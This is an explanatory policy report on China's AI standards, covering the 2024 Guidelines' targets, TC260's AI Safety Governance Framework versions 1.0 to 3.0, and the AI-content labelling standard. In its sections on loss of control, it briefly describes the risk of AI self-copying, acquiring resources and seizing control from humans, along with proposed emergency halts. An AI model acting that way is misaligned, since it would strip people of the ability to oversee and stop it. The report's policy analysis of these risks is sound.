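The Guidelines set 2026 targets of more than 50 new national and industry standards, more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards, and Chinese participation in at least 20 international standards.

China has probably met the first target. Securities Times (证券时报), citing CCTV, reported in June 2026 that China had issued more than 40 national AI standards since the start of 2025. That count excludes industry standards and any standards issued in the second half of 2024. The "nearly 200" key standards that MIIT announced in August can't show whether the target was met, because the figure has no starting date.

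Some of the recent output carries less weight than the word "standard" suggests, because its formal status is that of "guiding technical documents". One example is a series on how AI agents identify, find and communicate with one another, which the market regulator approved in June. Ma (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, reports this status and says CESI led the work with more than 30 partners, including Huawei and Tsinghua University. Ma counted eight documents in the series and the Beijing News seven. Three documents on AI in the steel industry, which Xinhua reported in October 2026, have the same status. They classify uses of AI in steelmaking, set requirements for training data and rate the maturity of services based on large models.

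The target for companies is hard to check, and the reports on MIIT's August briefing give no figure for it. SESEC understood it to cover companies that take part in official promotion sessions, in which case the ministry could reach 1,000 even if no company changed its products.

The Guidelines set a modest international target, requiring only participation in 20 international AI standards. By November 2026, China was leading the drafting of 78, according to the Southern Metropolis Daily. Some of these projects may have begun before the Guidelines, but about a quarter of them would be enough to meet the target.

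None of the three targets concerns safety or ethics in particular, so China could meet them all with standards for chips and steelworks.

As of October 2025, CSET had not seen a 2025 edition of the Guidelines. The closest new document since then is a guide to AI measurement, which the market regulator and the planning ministry issued in 2026. Huanqiu said the guide was meant to settle which properties of AI to measure and how to make the results comparable. The guide complements the 2024 Guidelines rather than replacing them.

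## How is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework connected to the guidelines?

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, issued its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, ten weeks after the 2024 Guidelines appeared online. The Guidelines list the standards China needs, while the Governance Framework lists AI risks and what each party should do about them. The Governance Framework doesn't cite the Guidelines or any white paper, but it covers many of the same topics, and TC260's plan for putting it into practice has nearly the same headings as the safety branch of category G.

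### Risks and measures in the first version

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) sets out four principles:

- encourage innovation, but act promptly on threats to national security, the public interest or individual rights
- track new risks and adjust the response quickly
- combine technical controls with management, and hold developers, service providers and users each responsible for their part
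- cooperate with other countries

TC260 then sorted 26 risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, and application risks from the way people use it.

| Source of risk | Examples | Main technical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent: models and algorithms | Unexplained output, bias, false statements, attacks that trick the model | Make reasoning easier to explain; follow secure development standards |
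| Inherent: data | Unlawful collection, poisoned training data, careless annotation, leaks | Respect privacy rules; filter data; exclude data on weapons |
| Inherent: systems | Backdoors, misuse of computing facilities, cut-off supplies of chips | Label outputs; repair flaws; check suppliers |
| Application: cyberspace | False or unlabelled content, leaked secrets, cyberattacks | Protect models from tampering; control the output of sensitive data |
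| Application: real world | Accidents, crime, weapons | Restrict services to their intended uses; trace who uses them |
| Application: cognition | "Information cocoons", propaganda | Detect false output; limit the profiling of users |
| Application: ethics | Discrimination, disruption of the social order, loss of control over AI | Filter training data; prepare emergency controls in key sectors |

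TC260's framework pairs every risk with at least one technical measure, but some of the measures fit their risks badly. For example, it pairs the risk that criminals use AI to launch cyberattacks with a measure that protects models from tampering, which does nothing to stop an attacker whose model hasn't been tampered with.

Ten further measures are organisational. TC260 wanted the authorities to register AI systems above an unspecified threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, and to require safety protection for them from design to maintenance. It also recommended emergency plans and drills, standards for ethical review, and an international institution for AI governance within the United Nations.

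The last part gives ten points of advice each to developers and service providers, nine to users in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure, and six to the general public. For example, developers should be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version, and service providers should report safety incidents to the authorities. Users in key sectors should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. The advice to the public includes protecting children from addiction.

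None of this is binding. SESEC called the Governance Framework a broad "toolbox", and expected new Chinese standards largely to follow its basic elements.

### Loss of human control in the three versions

The last risk on TC260's list is that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. *AI Safety in China #17*, a Concordia AI newsletter on Chinese safety work, described the treatment of such frontier risks as "substantial". But the only technical measure listed for this one is emergency controls for AI in key sectors, which would not cover a model still inside a developer's laboratory.

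Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes three main changes. TC260 added a class of "derivative" risks, which covers the wider effects of mass adoption, such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. It also introduced five grades of risk, from low to "extremely serious", and organized the advice by life cycle stage instead of by audience. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* traces the derivative class back to version 1.0, but that version, published in 2024, has only two classes and puts some of these concerns under ethics.

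*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that version 2.0 also covered catastrophic risks in more depth. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control, meaning that people should keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, TC260 suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control", which would let an operator halt a system. These are more relevant to loss of control than the 2024 measure, but they depend on the operator noticing the problem in time and the switch still working. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology quoted in the paper, counted the attention to extreme risks among the most important updates.

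TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released in September, lists preventing loss of control as a fifth principle, beside the four from 2024. Its preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of its progress will go beyond what humans can predict and control. A new appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with two for the principles of trustworthy AI. The preface attributes this focus to AI's move from answering questions to carrying out tasks, which means that risks that used to stay online now reach the physical world.

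An analyst interviewed in May 2026 for ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda, and cited version 2.0 of the framework as one sign. But the analyst also thought the government had not yet made up its mind about AI safety.

### No citations, and only some shared institutions

The 2024 Governance Framework cites only one policy document, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which MIIT and its co-signatories also cited in the 2024 Guidelines. TC260 could easily have cited the Guidelines too, since they were already public and the CAC, whose deputy director chairs the committee, had signed them. The preface to version 3.0 of the Framework names versions 1.0 and 2.0 as its basis.

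The institutional connection is closer. The CAC endorsed or guided every version of the Governance Framework. CESI is TC260's secretariat, was the first-named author on the committee's 2019 and 2023 security white papers, and supplied one of the main drafters of the 2024 Guidelines, so its staff were well placed to carry ideas from one document to another.

There is no evidence that CESI wrote the Governance Framework. The 2024 text names no drafters. According to the CAC's announcement of version 2.0, translated by Geopolitechs, the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, organised the work. Sheehan and Singer report that its acknowledgements include China's most influential government-linked technical organisations, along with laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the China Academy of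 Cyberspace Research and a data and technology centre belonging to the CAC. CESI could be among the other "professional institutions" that the announcement doesn't name. But the bodies named in the announcements come from the CAC's side of government, whereas CESI and the 2024 Guidelines belong more to MIIT's.

### What the texts have in common

| Subject | 2019 principles and attributes | 2024 Guidelines, category G | Governance Framework, 2024 |
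|---|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | "Human orientation" | No | "People-centered approach" |
| Responsibility | "Parity of authority and responsibility" | Only traceability | Advice for four groups |
| Different rules for different uses | "Classification" | No | Tiered management |
| Fairness and robustness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about how AI works | Transparency | Explainability | Both |
| Privacy | Yes | Not by name | Yes |
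| Controllability | Mainly about misuse by people | No | Also covers AI that seizes control |
| Ethical review | No | Yes | Yes |
| Labels on AI-generated content | No | Yes | Yes |

Both editions of the Guidelines left out the three principles of TC260's 2019 Security White Paper, but all three have counterparts in the Governance Framework. So do the attributes that the white paper added for AI. The Global AI Governance Initiative is a more likely source for the principles than the white paper, because the Initiative also calls for a people-centred approach, tiered management and AI that stays under human control, and TC260 cites the Initiative but not the white paper.

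The Framework and category G of the Guidelines overlap on practical subjects. Both call for ethical review and labels on AI-generated content, and both cover traceability. Careless annotation of training data, one of TC260's inherent risks, matches the Guidelines' heading "safety labelling". TC260 also divided the inherent risks into models and algorithms, data, and systems, which resembles two of the six headings from 2019, "data, algorithms and models" and "technology and systems". This is weak evidence of borrowing, because any engineer might divide an AI system that way.

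The documents differ most in how they organise their material. The 2019 white paper and category G classify standards, whereas TC260 started from harms and looked for ways to prevent them. Its framework therefore covers dangers that have no heading in category G and are not among the 2019 principles and attributes. One is that AI could help people without expert knowledge make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Another is that foreign actors could use it for "cognitive warfare", meaning propaganda that undermines public opinion or the political system. TC260 also treated foreign export restrictions as a safety risk because they can cut off China's supply of chips and software, though readers outside China would probably call that an industrial problem.

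### TC260's plan for safety standards

TC260 began turning the Governance Framework into a list of standards within five months of releasing it. From 26 January to 21 February 2025, it invited comments on a draft AI Security Standards System. According to SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025), the draft supports the Governance Framework and identifies the key standards that would reduce the Framework's three kinds of inherent risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported that plans for technical standards included frontier risks in early 2025.

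MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025) lists the parts of the draft:

- foundations
- security management
- key technologies
- testing and evaluation
- products and applications

Four of these five match headings in the 2019 Security White Paper and both editions of the Guidelines, although management has moved up to second place. The fifth, "Key technologies", seems to combine the other two headings, one on data, algorithms and models and the other on technology and systems.

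This is the clearest link between the Governance Framework and the earlier documents. The Governance Framework does not use the six headings, but when TC260 had to plan standards, it returned to something very close to them. Some of the resemblance would have arisen anyway, because every field of standards needs terms, tests and management rules. But TC260 more plausibly reused the scheme out of habit than arrived at it by coincidence, since the scheme had been in its own white paper since 2019 and CESI was still its secretariat.

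### One standard from start to finish: labels on AI-generated content

Labelling of AI-generated content began as a heading and became a binding standard, so it is a good test of what the Guidelines achieve.

The legal duty to label AI-generated content came before the guidelines. The CAC, MIIT and the police ministry issued a regulation on "deep synthesis" (text, images, sound or video made with AI) that came into force in January 2023. It required providers to put a clear label on content that could mislead the public. That August, TC260 published a practice guide on how to label the output of generative AI services. MIIT's draft guidelines followed in January 2024 and listed "content identifiers" as a heading under safety. The final version kept the heading but added no technical requirements or deadline.

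The Governance Framework was more specific. It called for standards and regulations on explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit ones, which software can read in a file's data. The requirements were to cover where the content is created, how it travels and where it is distributed. Within a week, the CAC published draft measures on labelling, and a draft national standard came out at the same time. Both could not have been written in a week, so TC260's proposals on labelling described work that was nearly ready.

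In March 2025 the CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued the final measures, which require service providers to add labels and online platforms to check for them. The mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025, the same day as the measures. Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a guide from a compliance firm, explains that the standard sets the format of explicit labels, the data fields for implicit ones and the placement of watermarks.

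Regulation influenced the labelling standard far more than the Guidelines did. Providers had already been required to label misleading content for a year when the draft Guidelines first mentioned labelling, and the CAC's measures created the need for a common format. The Guidelines provided for a standard that regulators already wanted. Sheehan and Singer include labelling among the standards mapped out in TC260's January 2025 plan, and they say the Governance Framework has a record of driving domestic standards. The dates do not support that claim for labelling, because the draft standard was already public when TC260 released the plan.

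### Other safety standards since 2025

Three more standards on generative AI, all recommended, took effect in 2025, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The best known is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which the State Administration for Market Regulation issued with SAC in April and which took effect on 1 November. In a note to its translation, CSET said it was unclear whether anyone could enforce the stricter requirements, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese AI companies and how quickly they replace their models.

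Another standard finalised that April covers the safety of data used to train and fine-tune generative models. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* dates the public draft to 3 April 2024, three months before the final Guidelines and five months before the Governance Framework. So neither document can have started the project, although both cover its subject.

The Governance Framework is a more likely source for the standard on grading risks. Version 2.0 introduced the grades, which depend on how intelligent a system is, what it does and how widely people use it. Sheehan and Singer report that, ten days after its release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on the subject. They found the grading scheme "a bit bureaucratic" and still quite general, but TC260 intended industry regulators to adapt it, and a grade would matter to companies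 once a regulator attached duties to it.

TC260 also issues practice guidelines, which it can produce faster than national standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that TC260 released one on AI emergencies in September 2025, which sets out how to classify, grade and respond to security incidents. The Governance Framework had recommended an emergency response mechanism a year earlier. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on AI Browser Security Practice* (2026) reports that the committee opened a two-week consultation on guidelines for AI browsers in July 2026.

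Analysts mostly expect the Governance Framework to have more effect than its legal status suggests. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and that it keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates. It calls version 1.0 a "declaration" and version 2.0 an "instruction manual". *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes a similar shift, from a static list of risks to managing them throughout a system's life. Sheehan and Singer compared version 2.0 with the voluntary AI risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, and predicted that China would turn its own framework into binding standards and regulation much faster.

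Sheehan and Singer also concluded that TC260 was writing mainly for the Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers that would have to put the framework into practice. The English editions of each version and the references to international cooperation suggest a diplomatic purpose, but version 2.0 came out at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the United Nations General Assembly, where China presented a different initiative. They judged that Beijing still gave more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, though its closer attention to technical detail suggested that its talk of safety might be becoming more than symbolic. They expected control of political content, which had driven most of China's binding AI rules until then, to remain the priority.
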